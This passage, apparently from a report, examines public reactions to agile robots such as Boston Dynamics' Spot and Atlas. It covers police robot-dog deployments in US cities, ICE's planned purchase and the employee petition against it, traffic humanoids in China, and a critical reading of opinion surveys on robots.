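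The pity doesn't seem to require a belief that the robot is conscious. In the experiment by Küster and colleagues, people who saw Atlas mistreated thought it deserved more compassion and protection than did people who saw it left alone, but they didn't rate it as significantly more conscious. Spot seemed more conscious than Atlas when neither was mistreated, perhaps because it opened a door, yet people thought a mistreated Atlas deserved more compassion than a mistreated Spot.

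Sympathy is therefore poor evidence that people would accept such a robot near them, because its ability to stay upright when shoved does not reassure someone standing in its way.

### Whether science fiction is to blame

Robert Playter, while chief executive of Boston Dynamics, dismissed negative reactions to the company's robots as "fiction". He attributed them to the "rogue robot story" and to misunderstandings of the technology. His explanation has some merit. Nothing in the videos suggests that Spot will rebel against people, so those who predict this presumably got the idea elsewhere.

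Explicit references to fiction are fairly rare, however. The tweets about Boston Dynamics' robot dogs mention the television series *Black Mirror* 1,041 times and *Terminator* 400 times, equal to about 1.2% and 0.4% of the number of tweets. Wasielewska found 632 references to science fiction in her 29,365 comments, or about 2%. These counts miss people who absorbed the idea of a killer robot from films without naming one, so they are a lower limit on the influence of fiction.

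Real robots also influence fiction. The *Black Mirror* episode that people mention most in connection with Spot is "Metalhead", in which robot dogs hunt people down. Boston Dynamics' robots inspired the episode, so the resemblance that viewers notice is deliberate.

The researchers who studied the tweets answer Playter mainly by arguing that suspicion about military use has a factual basis. Military funding helped develop Boston Dynamics' technology. Marc Raibert, the company's founder, said in 2019 that the company would "probably have military customers". In 2021 the French armed forces tried Spot in combat exercises, and the New York police also tested it. The chief executive of Ghost Robotics, a competitor, has said its robot dog can be used for purposes up to and including "actually destroying a target".

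Boston Dynamics forbids customers to use its robot dog, Spot, to harm or intimidate people. When a New York art collective mounted a paintball gun on a Spot in 2021 and let internet users fire it in a gallery, the company condemned the project. The company's rule may reassure people about Spot, but competitors don't have to adopt it, and someone who sees a robot dog on the street may not know who made it.

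Playter and the researchers are partly talking about different fears. A robot that turns on humanity by itself is still fiction, but an army could use an armed robot dog as soon as a manufacturer was willing to sell it one, and people who fear that distrust the operator.

The facts about military funding show that this suspicion can be reasonable, but people may be suspicious for other reasons. Someone who worries about armed robot dogs may have read about Ghost Robotics or watched "Metalhead", and researchers can't tell which from a tweet that only says "terrifying".

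## Police robot dogs and patrol robots

Police in several American cities have acquired robots, giving residents an actual case to argue about, whereas people who watch Spot on YouTube can only guess who might use it and on whom. More was at stake in these arguments than in YouTube comments, because a city could keep the robot or get rid of it. But protesters, like commenters, are self-selected, so the disputes don't show what most residents thought.

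### New York's Digidog

The New York Police Department leased a Spot in 2020 and nicknamed it Digidog. Officers took it out only a handful of times, including to a hostage situation in the Bronx and a public housing block in Manhattan, according to Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea*. As photographs and videos of the robot spread, the public complained, followed by elected officials. The department abruptly ended the lease in April 2021.

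Many people found Digidog creepy, while others objected to its cost or thought it threatened civil liberties. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023), which discusses reactions to police robots in several US cities, adds that the police had not involved the affected communities and did not always answer requests for information about the robots' purpose. It quotes a description of one robot as "another danger for Black & Latino residents". Some people also feared the robots' futuristic look.

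David Gunkel, a communication scholar who also worked on the experiment with videos of Spot and Atlas, told Scientific American that the robot's design, the place and the timing all mattered. He thought the way Spot moved made it imposing. Public housing residents already had much less power than the police, and a large machine made the imbalance worse. The robot also arrived when many Americans were questioning how the police spent money and treated minorities.

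Gunkel pointed out that people had felt sorry for Spot a few years earlier, when Boston Dynamics' engineers kicked it on video. The robot's body therefore can't fully explain the anger in New York, although the people who pitied Spot may not have been the same people who protested against Digidog. He predicted a very different response if the police had used the robot to rescue someone from a fire or dispose of a bomb.

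In April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams announced that Digidog would return. Kelly (2025) reports in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* that the department later bought two Spots, according to Boston Dynamics. The robot looked much the same as before, but the city's leadership had changed when Adams, a former police captain, became mayor in 2022.

New York also tried the Knightscope K5, a much less agile security robot. It is about five feet tall, moves on wheels and looks a little like R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Attitudes Toward AI-powered Robots in Policing* that the city retired its K5 in February 2024 after a two-month trial in the Times Square subway station. Vandals had repeatedly damaged it, people worried about privacy and surveillance, and hardly anyone had pressed its emergency button. The K5 can't climb stairs or jump, so people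 can evidently dislike a police robot even when it isn't agile.

### Honolulu, San Francisco and Los Angeles

During the pandemic, Honolulu's police spent about $150,000 of federal relief money on a Spot and used it to take temperatures at a tent shelter for the homeless. The police argued that the robot protected officers, shelter staff and residents from infection, and said that no resident had told them it was scary. The American Civil Liberties Union of Hawaii found the practice dehumanising and thought the police considered it acceptable only because the people were homeless. Honolulu's police, unlike New York's, stood by their robot. Critics still bring up the case, and Popa's *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (2026) mentions it.

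The lack of complaints in Honolulu is weak evidence that residents were comfortable. They depended on the shelter for somewhere to sleep and would have had to complain to police officers. Some may have been glad that nobody had to come close to them with a thermometer. It would probably have taken an interviewer independent of the police to find out how residents felt.

In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill someone who posed an imminent threat to life, if other options had failed or would fail. The board had to consider the policy because a state law, AB 481, required police to seek approval for their military-style equipment. The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots but might use one to carry explosives to a violent suspect. Dallas police had killed a gunman this way in 2016 after he shot five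 officers dead. Protesters gathered at City Hall, and a week after the vote the board reversed itself. It banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

The robots in San Francisco were bomb-disposal machines on wheels or tracks, not robot dogs or humanoids. People objected to what the police might do with them, so the dispute is evidence about trust in the operator, with hardly any bearing on how people react to agility. But agility could strengthen the same objection, because an armed robot that can climb stairs and open doors can reach more people.

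In May 2023, the Los Angeles City Council voted 8 to 4 to accept a Spot robot dog worth about $278,000 from the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private charity that supports the police department. The police said they would use it only in dangerous incidents such as armed standoffs, and would not fit it with weapons or facial recognition. The council required regular reports on its use.

Opponents in Los Angeles argued that the robot would extend surveillance and make the police more like an army, and that Black and Latino neighbourhoods would suffer most. The robot was a gift, so its purchase price can't explain the four votes against it. The promises about weapons and facial recognition didn't persuade those four members either, and such promises reassure only people who trust the police to keep them.

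### The spread to bomb squads

By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and similar emergencies) in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to figures Boston Dynamics gave to Kelly. Houston had three Spots, and the Massachusetts State Police had two. The United States has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so very few have a robot dog, but Boston Dynamics said police interest had surged over the previous two years.

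Police defend using Spot on the grounds that it can go first into places where a person might die. In 2024, a man in Hyannis, Massachusetts, held his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The police sent in Spot to corner him, then used tear gas and arrested him. That same year, the force's Spot also helped assess a chemical accident at a school. In 2022, police in St. Petersburg, Florida, sent a Spot to see whether a man was armed after he crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son.

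John Ragosa, the trooper who operated Spot in Hyannis, told Kelly that the suspect was stunned and seemed to be thinking, "What is this dog?" His account suggests that a robot's strangeness can help police in a standoff, where a few seconds of confusion may give officers time to act. The same confusion is a drawback in a housing block, where most people who meet the robot have done nothing wrong.

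These cases show how Spot can help, but not how often it saves anyone. Police bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, so the alternative to Spot is often an older robot rather than an officer. Spot can climb stairs and open doors more easily than a robot on tracks. Robin Murphy, a retired computer scientist at Texas A&M University, told Kelly that the question is whether the extra mobility is worth the cost and complexity. Each of the Massachusetts robots cost about $250,000 with its accessories. To answer Murphy's question, police departments would have to record how often their older robots failed to reach places Spot could have reached.

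Civil liberties campaigners can accept that Spot can save lives and still want limits on its use. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that calling the machine a dog makes police technology seem friendly. She wanted public oversight and laws on its use, because a manufacturer can do little to control a robot once the police have it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, feared that overusing robots would make the police seem less human and damage their ties with communities, but he supported using them in situations that the police had specified in writing beforehand. On that view, using Spot in a hostage rescue could be justified even if using it on routine patrols was not.

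The 60 teams are weak evidence that most communities accept police robot dogs. Some may, but in others people may not know the robot exists. Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2025), in *Community Attitudes Toward the Use of Technology in Law Enforcement*, surveyed residents of Leon County, Florida, about equipment their police might be using. More than 80% were wrong or unsure about whether the police used automatic licence plate readers, which they did. If people are equally unaware of a robot in a bomb squad's garage, we can't infer much from the absence of protest about what they would think of it.

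### Seattle and the immigration agency

Seattle's police bought a Spot robot dog for their bomb squad with little public debate before the football World Cup in the summer of 2026. They unveiled it in November, when KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026) presented it as a way to keep the squad and the public safe. The Seattle Focal's *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026) put the price at more than $362,000.

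In April, the city council had approved the federal grant that helped pay for the robot, as TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026) also reports. According to The Seattle Focal, the vote was unanimous and council members did not discuss the robot, which appeared only briefly in a much larger funding package. The city's technology department finished its surveillance review three days after the vote and found that the robot could collect data that identified people, but that a 2023 policy already covered this.

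The Seattle Focal questioned the robot's cost and the secrecy around it, not its appearance. The police were already planning to buy a second Spot but would not explain why they needed it, and they said little about how they had used the first. Neither of the year's two most serious bomb threats involved an explosive. The robot could still be useful, because a bomb squad has to treat a suspicious bag as dangerous until it knows what is inside.

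Gunkel had expected people to accept uses such as bomb disposal, and Seattle's robot has so far caused much less trouble than Digidog did, which is consistent with his prediction. But Seattle also bought its robot five years later and with less publicity, so the comparison can't show that the robot's task made the difference. The police in Bakersfield, California, were also considering a robot dog in 2026, according to KUZZ's *Bakersfield Police* (2026).

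The year's angriest dispute was over an announced plan by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, to spend up to $2 million on Spot robot dogs. NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026) quotes the stated purpose as "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might be dangerous for people. Terpstra's *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (2026) gives border tunnels as an example.

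The agency's parent department ordered four modified Spots, called Cerberus, from the company Radeco. The robots have thermal cameras and robotic arms, and can detect radiation and toxic gases. The department's researchers had first responders try one out in El Paso, Texas. In a press release that Newsroom America republished as *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), the researchers described Cerberus as a way to look into a hazardous area from a distance.

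Hundreds of Boston Dynamics employees asked the company to stop the $1.3 million sale. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026) reported nearly 300 signatures. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported more than 300, about a fifth of the workforce. The employees cited a 2025 immigration raid in which agents detained 475 workers at a Georgia factory owned by Hyundai, Boston Dynamics' parent company. Managers said the sale would go ahead.

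The petition is the clearest evidence in these cases that people can distrust a robot's operator without fearing the robot. Boston Dynamics' employees know how Spot works better than almost anyone, have presumably spent a lot of time around it, and are unlikely to have based their views of it on *Black Mirror*. Yet hundreds of them did not want this customer to have it. Being familiar with a robot, or enjoying a few minutes at its controls in a shopping mall, may do nothing to change an objection to who uses it.

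An outside campaign, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, asked Massachusetts to take back a $25 million tax credit from the company. The campaign called Boston Dynamics a typically "good corporate citizen" and directed its anger at ICE. It also warned that the robot dogs could knock down doors and attack people with toxic irritants. The equipment that Newsroom America described was for inspection, but campaigners might reasonably worry that ICE would find other uses for the robots later.

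Boston Dynamics bans the use of Spot to harm or intimidate people, but the ban offers limited protection. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that if agents used the robots to corner migrants, the manufacturer couldn't override them. The practical checks would be the agent holding the controller, how the government had set up its network, and lawsuits or public pressure afterwards.

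Employees had stopped a different sale earlier in 2026, one involving flash-bang grenades, which stun people with light and noise. Semafor reported in *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* that several employees raised concerns at a company-wide meeting and that Boston Dynamics backed out soon afterwards. The company gave up a new source of income even though it partly depends on money from Spot to develop its humanoid. It may have found a sale involving grenades harder to defend than one for tunnel inspection, but the reasons for its different decisions aren't public.

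### Humanoids on traffic duty in China

Police humanoids are most common in China, where they mainly direct traffic. The Hangzhou company SUPCON has put 15 of its T2 robots at intersections in the city since May 2026, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). SUPCON said nearly 50 were working in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year.

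The T2 is 1.88 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms, slightly more than Atlas, but it moves on wheels and isn't agile. It makes a traffic officer's standard hand signals in time with the lights. It uses cameras and radar to detect people riding electric bikes without helmets, pedestrians crossing on red and drivers stopping over the line, and politely warns them. It can't arrest anyone. It works by itself from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., moving between fixed positions, and officers can monitor it from a central system.

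SUPCON said the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings and had helped cut helmetless riding and stopping over the line by more than 40%. Reuters couldn't verify those figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its questions. Even if the figures are right, they don't measure trust. A rider might put on a helmet because she likes the robot, fears a fine, or is tired of getting public warnings from a machine.

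Other cities have similar machines. In October 2026, a 1.73-metre robot called Xiao'an began directing traffic outside the old city of Jingzhou, according to *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (People's Daily Online, 2026). In Hangzhou, a traffic officer works across a junction from a robot that *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls his "new colleague".

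Hangxing No. 2, a more agile humanoid, joined a patrol team at four points around a sports centre for the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November 2026. It is a police version of DEEP Robotics' two-legged DR02, and its jobs included watching intersections, warning people about traffic violations and answering questions. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, called it one of the most eye-catching parts of the event's traffic management. A marathon crowd expects a spectacle, so its reaction might be a poor guide to how people would feel about meeting the robot on an ordinary evening.

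Chen and colleagues argue that China can deploy police robots quickly because the public welcomes AI and puts up little resistance. Their evidence of enthusiasm is a survey about AI in general, which can't show what people think of a police robot at their own intersection. The lack of visible protest isn't good evidence of acceptance either, because people in China who dislike a police robot have fewer safe ways to say so than New Yorkers had in 2021, and state media such as People's Daily have little reason to look for them.

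The traffic robots also do a different job from Digidog. They stand in the open at a busy junction, everyone can see what they are for, and they don't enter anyone's home. New Yorkers might tolerate such a robot too, and people in Hangzhou might object to a robot dog in the corridor outside their flat. Comparing the two cities therefore can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the task.

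### Asking residents and officers

There is little research on what residents think of police robots. Few if any researchers have surveyed a representative sample of residents before and after a police robot arrived, and few experiments have varied the robot's task or weapons. Some studies help explain the objections, but they were limited to small groups, police officers, or other technology.

For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in the summer and autumn of 2020. They showed each person photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street, with a Knightscope K5 security robot edited into each one. None of the 17 had knowingly encountered a security robot.

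The robot's presence reassured some people because they thought it would deter criminals. Others took it as a sign of danger. One woman said that seeing a robot patrolling a car park would make her wonder whether something had happened there and whether she was in an unsafe part of the city. People in the Seoul street study had a similar reaction to a humanoid during the day. A robot can therefore make a street feel less safe even if nobody is afraid of the robot itself.

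Several women said they would feel safer with a robot guard than with a human one. One said she would be more scared of a human guard in a dark car park, because a machine has no bad intentions. Another said that at least a robot wouldn't grope her during a search. Earlier studies that Marcu and colleagues cite have mixed results on whether women trust security robots more than men do, and *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* cites one in which women were less receptive to patrolling police robots. The results might differ partly because people compare robots with different alternatives, since a woman could prefer a robot to a male guard but still prefer a street with neither.

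People were also uneasy about not knowing who was in control. They worried about errors if the robot made its own decisions, and about the operator's agenda if a human controlled it. They disagreed about whom to trust. One person would not want ICE or the local police to have security robots, another thought the government was more accountable than a private company, and a third worried most about corporations.

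Seventeen interviews can show what reasons people have, but not how common those reasons are. The group included no Black participants and nobody over 64. The lack of Black participants is a serious gap because some of the strongest objections to police robots concern Black neighbourhoods. The interviews took place during the protests that followed several police killings, which may have made people think more about race and policing than usual. The K5 has wheels, so the study provides little evidence about reactions to legs or agility.

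Chen and colleagues surveyed a much larger sample, but all 1,194 participants were police officers in a city in northern China. In May 2025, the officers watched two 30-second simulated videos of humanoid robots. In one, a friendly-looking robot comforted a girl who couldn't find her parents. In the other, a robot met a suspicious person in a dark alley, used facial recognition and gathered intelligence. After each video, officers answered seven questions about whether they supported such a robot, for a total score between 7 and 42.

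Officers' average support was 31.45 for the service robot and 32.01 for the crime-fighting robot, both well above the midpoint of 24.5. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, less than a tenth of a point per question on a six-point scale. Officers who supported one robot also tended to support the other (a correlation of .81), so they seem to have been judging police robots in general more than each robot's particular job.

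The small preference could come from the robot's task, its appearance or the order of the videos, because the two robots also looked different and the officers apparently all saw the friendly one first. The officers volunteered through police chat groups, so those interested in robots may have been more likely to answer. Support was higher among officers who said they knew more about AI and among those who felt their organisation supported its use.

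None of this measures what residents want. An officer might see the robot in the alley as a colleague who faces the danger for him, but a resident walking home through the same alley could be taken for the "suspicious person". Residents might prefer, by a wide margin, the robot that helps lost children, or they might object to facial recognition in both robots.

Some experiments have tested how a security robot's manners affect people. According to Marcu and colleagues, people found polite robot guards friendlier, fairer and less intimidating. In another study they describe, how aggressive a security robot seemed did not strongly affect whether people followed its directions. People may obey a robot they dislike, so a police department that measures only obedience could miss that dislike.

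Researchers could properly study residents' views on police robots by sampling at random, as Stults and colleagues did in Leon County. In late 2023 they mailed invitations to 15,000 randomly chosen addresses and received 1,915 completed surveys. The respondents were whiter, richer and better educated than the county as a whole, but they had not come forward out of anger about a particular machine. The survey covered seven technologies, including street cameras, facial recognition and body cameras, but not robots.

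At least half of the respondents thought each technology was useful for reducing crime. About a third thought street cameras and facial recognition infringed on their privacy. Black and Hispanic respondents were more sceptical than white respondents of facial recognition and plate readers, but more supportive of the centre where police monitor live information. So people who object to one police technology may welcome another, and opinions about cameras are not a reliable substitute for opinions about a robot that can climb stairs with cameras.

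An online poll can be much weaker evidence than the Leon County survey even if it looks more relevant. Police1, a news site for police officers, asked its readers *Should the NYPD have returned its robot dog following public criticism*. Of 823 votes, 90% were against returning it. With a random sample of New Yorkers, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, and the department could have claimed overwhelming support, but these votes came from readers who chose to respond on a police news site.

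But the voters were readers of a police news site who chose to vote, and nothing suggests that most of them lived in New York. They also had to agree with the reasons included in each answer, either that the robot should stay because new technology helps solve crime and improves safety, or that it should be returned because the "optics were bad" and the money could go elsewhere. A New Yorker who thought Digidog was useful but objected to police taking it into public housing had no suitable answer.

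Researchers could have surveyed New Yorkers to separate those opinions. They could also have tested Gunkel's prediction by telling some people, chosen at random, that the police would use Spot to inspect suspected bombs, and telling others that it would accompany officers into public housing. Both groups would see the same robot, so any difference in support would come from its task. A city considering whether to buy a robot dog could ask residents these questions before deciding, and again a year after the robot arrived.

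## What general opinion surveys find

Pollsters choose whom they ask, so a good poll can represent the public in a way that protesters and YouTube commenters can't. But most polls ask about "robots" without showing one, as the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale does, so respondents have to imagine their own.

### Europe from 2012 to 2017

The best-known older series comes from Eurobarometer, the European Commission's polling programme, whose interviewers spoke to about 27,000 people across the European Union each time. The share with a positive view of robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014 and 61% in 2017. In 2017 the interviewers asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" together, so the second drop may partly reflect views of AI, but the larger drop came before that change.

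Americans seemed much less keen. Gonzalez reports in *Robot Servants?* that in an online survey of 2,021 people by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, 61% were somewhat or very uncomfortable with robots. Some of the contrast must come from differences in the questions asked. A person can view robots positively because they build cheap cars and still be uncomfortable with one in the kitchen.

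### Three polls about robots in American homes

In 2025, the share of Americans who seemed to want a home robot was 38%, 11% or 65%, depending on who asked.

YouGov polled 1,247 US adults online on 30 and 31 January, just after companies had shown household robot prototypes at a Las Vegas trade fair. Of those polled, 38% were interested in having a robot to help with household tasks. In August, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults, "How likely are you to buy a robot assistant like Optimus?", referring to Tesla's humanoid. According to Verasight's *Buying an Optimus-like robot assistant remains unlikely*, 11% said they were likely to buy one and 73% said they were unlikely to, including 50% who said "extremely unlikely". In November, the consultancy Altman Solon (2025) reported that 65% of more than 1,000 US consumers were interested in owning an "advanced home robot".

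Opinion can't have swung that far and back within a year. Being interested in a robot costs nothing, but buying a humanoid would cost thousands of dollars, and about half of the people in YouGov's poll would spend no more than $1,000 on a household robot. An "advanced home robot" sounds useful and needn't have legs. "Optimus" is a particular humanoid, and the name will have made some respondents think of Elon Musk. The 73% therefore includes people who fear humanoids, people who dislike Musk, and people who would like an Optimus but can't afford one.

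### Where people want robots

The largest recent survey comes from Hexagon, a measurement-technology company that also makes an industrial humanoid called AEON. The research firm Vitreous World questioned 9,000 adults and 9,000 children aged 8 to 18 in nine countries in October and November 2025. In the survey, "robot" meant any machine that carries out tasks by itself or with human guidance, so the answers cover factory arms and delivery machines as well as humanoids.

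Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026) gives most of the results on places and tasks. CXM's *UK Workers Want Robots in the Workplace for Heavy Lifting, Not Caregiving* adds the British figures.

| Adults who... | Nine countries | UK |
|---|---|---|
| are comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses | 63% | 53% |
| are comfortable with robots in the home | 46% | 32% |
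| are comfortable with robots in hospitals and clinics | 45% | 34% |
| are comfortable with robots in classrooms | 39% | 30% |
| prefer a robot to a human for heavy lifting | 68% | 56% |
| prefer a robot to a human for carrying and delivering | 54% | 38% |
| prefer a robot to a human for monitoring hazards | 52% | 34% |
| prefer a robot to a human for caregiving | 12% | 5% |

People would most like to give robots the job of heavy lifting, which is the one that most obviously needs strength. So strength itself doesn't put people off, at least when they can see a use for it. This may not hold for nursing and care work, where the heavy lifting involves moving people.

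The caregiving figure may understate how much robotic help people would accept. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist quoted by Hexagon, pointed out that most people say no to being "cared for by a robot" but yes to technology that helps them stay independent at home for longer. A machine that lifts someone out of bed could fit either description.

*Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that most people in the United States would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% with robots in the self-checkout area. The figures come from a July survey by YouGov and the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy. The gap may have little to do with safety, even though a robot in the stock room can't bump into customers, because a robot at the checkout also looks like a replacement for a cashier, or like a guard watching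 for shoplifters. Capelouto doesn't give the sample size, so it is hard to know how precise the 39% is.

### Humanoids compared with other home helpers

None of these surveys compares a humanoid with another machine that could do the same job. *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance* (Radka, Layne and Cakmak, 2025) makes that comparison with 76 people in the United States and Britain, recruited and paid through a research website. The sample is far too small for a population poll, but the participants at least knew what kind of robot they were judging.

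Participants looked at AI-generated pictures of a humanoid helping an older person with eight tasks, next to pictures of machines built for one task each, such as a stairlift or a robot vacuum cleaner. In the first of two studies, 28 of 40 people preferred the special-purpose machine for stairs and 25 preferred it for vacuuming. For dressing, 22 preferred the humanoid and 13 preferred the special-purpose machine, even though dressing someone means touching them. Perhaps people thought two hands would cope better with sleeves and buttons.

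When these 40 people had to choose for the home as a whole, 18 wanted several special-purpose machines, 15 wanted one humanoid and seven would accept either. A gap of three people is too small to show what the public prefers. In the second study, with 36 other people, the gap was wider, with 58% preferring the special-purpose machines and about 36% the humanoid. Depending on the task, between 17% and 56% said the humanoid was unacceptable.

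People's overall ratings of both kinds of robot were neutral or better for every task except stairs, where they rated the humanoid below neutral. This is reasonable, because a humanoid that falls on the stairs could take the person with it. People who need help on stairs would also find it hard to get out of a robot's way. PC Gamer ran an article on humanoids in the home under the quotation "It has to be 100 percent safe because I cannot escape it."

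Participants who explained their choices often gave practical reasons. They thought special-purpose machines would be cheaper, more reliable and less intrusive, and that a humanoid was too bulky for simple jobs. Someone can object to having a person-sized machine in a small flat without being afraid of it.

### Machine-like or human-like

In most polls that ask about appearance, more people prefer robots that look like machines than robots that look human, but the gap is smaller than headlines suggest. In Hexagon's survey, 28% of adults preferred machine-like robots and 22% preferred human-like ones, so about half expressed neither preference. The gap was wider among Britons, at 27% to 14%.

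Other pollsters found stronger objections. The University of Twente (2020) reported that 52% of respondents to a survey in several countries did not want robots in workplaces or public places to look human. United Robotics, which sells robots, surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, Canada, France, Italy and Germany. According to EEDesignIt's *Robot Acceptance Around the World*, 60% of them were uncomfortable with androids and didn't want them to resemble people or have human traits "like limbs or a face".

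The mention of limbs makes the 60% hard to interpret, because a robot such as Atlas can have limbs without being an android. The figure would include both respondents who object only to silicone skin and those who object to any robot with arms. In the same survey, 80% feared that "overly sentient androids" would take human jobs, but the word "overly" implies a problem and probably raised that figure.

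One poll avoided such loaded words and came closer to describing current humanoids. Respondents in Britain and the United States said how they would feel about seeing "autonomous human-shaped robots" as waiters, cashiers, receptionists and shop assistants. *Trusting the Machine*, published by Quirk's, concluded that the public was undecided, with Americans somewhat more open to the idea.

These answers don't measure eeriness, because most respondents saw no robot, and some may prefer a machine-like robot so that they can tell at a glance that they aren't talking to a person. Like the experiments, though, the answers indicate that makers of humanoids would gain little public acceptance by adding realistic skin and hair.

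### Hacking, jobs and injury

Hexagon asked adults what worried them most about the growing use of robots at work. Hexagon's *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports that 51% chose hacking or misuse that puts data and systems at risk, 41% chose physical malfunction or harm, and 41% chose job replacement.

The company infers that security worries people more than machines "going rogue". That is a fair reading of the ranking, but two in five respondents chose physical harm, and people could evidently choose several answers, since the percentages add up to more than 100. The categories also overlap. If a stranger takes control of a 90-kilogram humanoid, the physical danger to its owner may be more serious than the loss of data.

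In YouGov's poll about household robots, cost was the most common concern at 60%, followed by reliability (49%), privacy and data security (48%), safety for family members (43%) and lack of space (33%). Job displacement came last at 21%. That figure is probably so much lower than Hexagon's because household robots mostly replace unpaid chores that few people would miss.

The Americans in the Breakwater survey expected robots to start taking other people's jobs within five years, but not their own. If robots do replace many workers, these respondents can't all be right, though a plumber who expects robots to take warehouse jobs first may well be right. Similarly, participants in the second study by Radka and colleagues were not personally uneasy about robots, but tended to agree with statements about the harm robots might do to society. They agreed just as much with hopeful statements.

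Few pollsters ask people directly whether they are afraid of robots. A Hungarian survey that did found that 22% said they were afraid of humanoid and service robots, while 16% expected such robots to have a positive effect on people's lives (Trade Magazin, *Twenty-two out of a hundred Hungarians are afraid of humanoid robots*). Hexagon instead asked adults in nine countries about having a robot colleague, which 38% said would be frightening and 40% exciting. In Britain, 46% found the idea frightening and 28% exciting. The word "colleague" may itself have alarmed some people, since only 21% of adults in the nine countries thought robots should count as full colleagues.

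Hexagon also found that 86% of adults considered it essential to have clear rules on what robots can and can't do. Few people would want unclear rules, so this result doesn't show how strict respondents would like the rules to be.

### Age and gender

In most of these surveys, men and younger people are keener on robots. In YouGov's poll, 43% of men and 33% of women were interested in a household robot. The gap between age groups was wider, with 52% of people aged 18 to 34 interested, compared with 40% of those aged 35 to 54 and 26% of those aged 55 and over.

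Children in Hexagon's survey were 50% more likely than adults to see robots as full colleagues. The company describes this as a generational shift already under way, but a one-time survey can't show whether children will keep their views as they grow up. They may become as cautious as their parents once they have young children to protect and jobs they could lose. Children and adults already nearly agree about caregiving, for which only 16% of children would choose a robot.

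### Whether familiarity breeds trust

Compare the Cloud's *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots Are Least Visible* quotes Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher, who said of the Hexagon findings that "familiarity is the antidote to fear." Hexagon supports this mainly by comparing countries. In China, 75% of adults had seen or used a robot in real life and 63% would be comfortable with one at home, compared with 30% and 32% in Britain.

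One result in the same survey fits poorly with the idea that experience with robots reduces worry. Hexagon asked whether "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" described how people felt when thinking about robots. Worry was most common among adults in Britain (52%), followed by the United States and Brazil (45%), Germany and China (44%), India (42%), Switzerland (39%), Japan (35%) and South Korea (29%). Chinese adults had the most experience with robots, but they were as worried as Germans and much more worried than South Koreans. They were also the most excited about robots, at 81%.

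Even for comfort at home, Hexagon's national figures of 63% in China and 32% in Britain don't show that meeting a robot changes anyone's mind. The figures could be the same if, within each country, people who have met a robot were no more likely to welcome one at home than people who haven't.

Exposure to robots might explain part of the gap between Chinese and British opinion, but other things almost certainly explain most of it. If exposure explained the whole gap, so that Chinese and British people with the same experience had the same views, about 11% of people who had never met a robot would have to welcome one at home, against about 80% of people who had. Hardly any single experience changes opinions that much. In the RAI Institute's shopping mall study, driving Spot raised people's comfort with a robot at home by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and driving Spot is more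 engaging than walking past a delivery robot.

Causation could also run the other way. Companies put robots where customers welcome them, and people who like robots buy them and go to see them. A country that already liked robots would therefore have more exposure to them, even if exposure changed nobody's attitude.

A third factor may explain both. Britons were also the wariest of driverless vehicles in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. This looks like general caution about machines that act by themselves. Chinese respondents may have heard more from their government about the benefits of robots, and online panels in China may overrepresent people in cities, who see more robots and like new technology. How readily people agree with a pollster's statement, whatever its subject, also varies by country.

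Hexagon's figures for exposure may also include people who were thinking of an app when they said they had seen or used a robot. In its survey, 76% of Chinese adults and 56% of British adults considered AI chatbots to be robots.

Hexagon could run a better test with its existing data by comparing people in the same country who have and haven't met a robot. This would remove most of the differences between nations, but enthusiasts would still be more likely to have sought robots out. Without that comparison, the survey is weak evidence for a claim that suits its sponsor. Hexagon's chief technology officer said that people are most comfortable with robots in industry and that this is "precisely where our technologies already operate".

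Familiarity can also grow while attitudes get worse. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 70% of Americans said they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. Semafor reported from the same poll that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% over the past year. Knowing about AI is different from being near a robot, but the result is evidence against assuming that acceptance will grow automatically.

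The effect of familiarity presumably also depends on the robot. Szollosy told Hexagon that fear often disappears when people meet a robot, "especially a small, friendly one". Atlas is not small or especially friendly-looking. No population survey has asked people about it before and after they met it.

### Fear of robots and fear of AI

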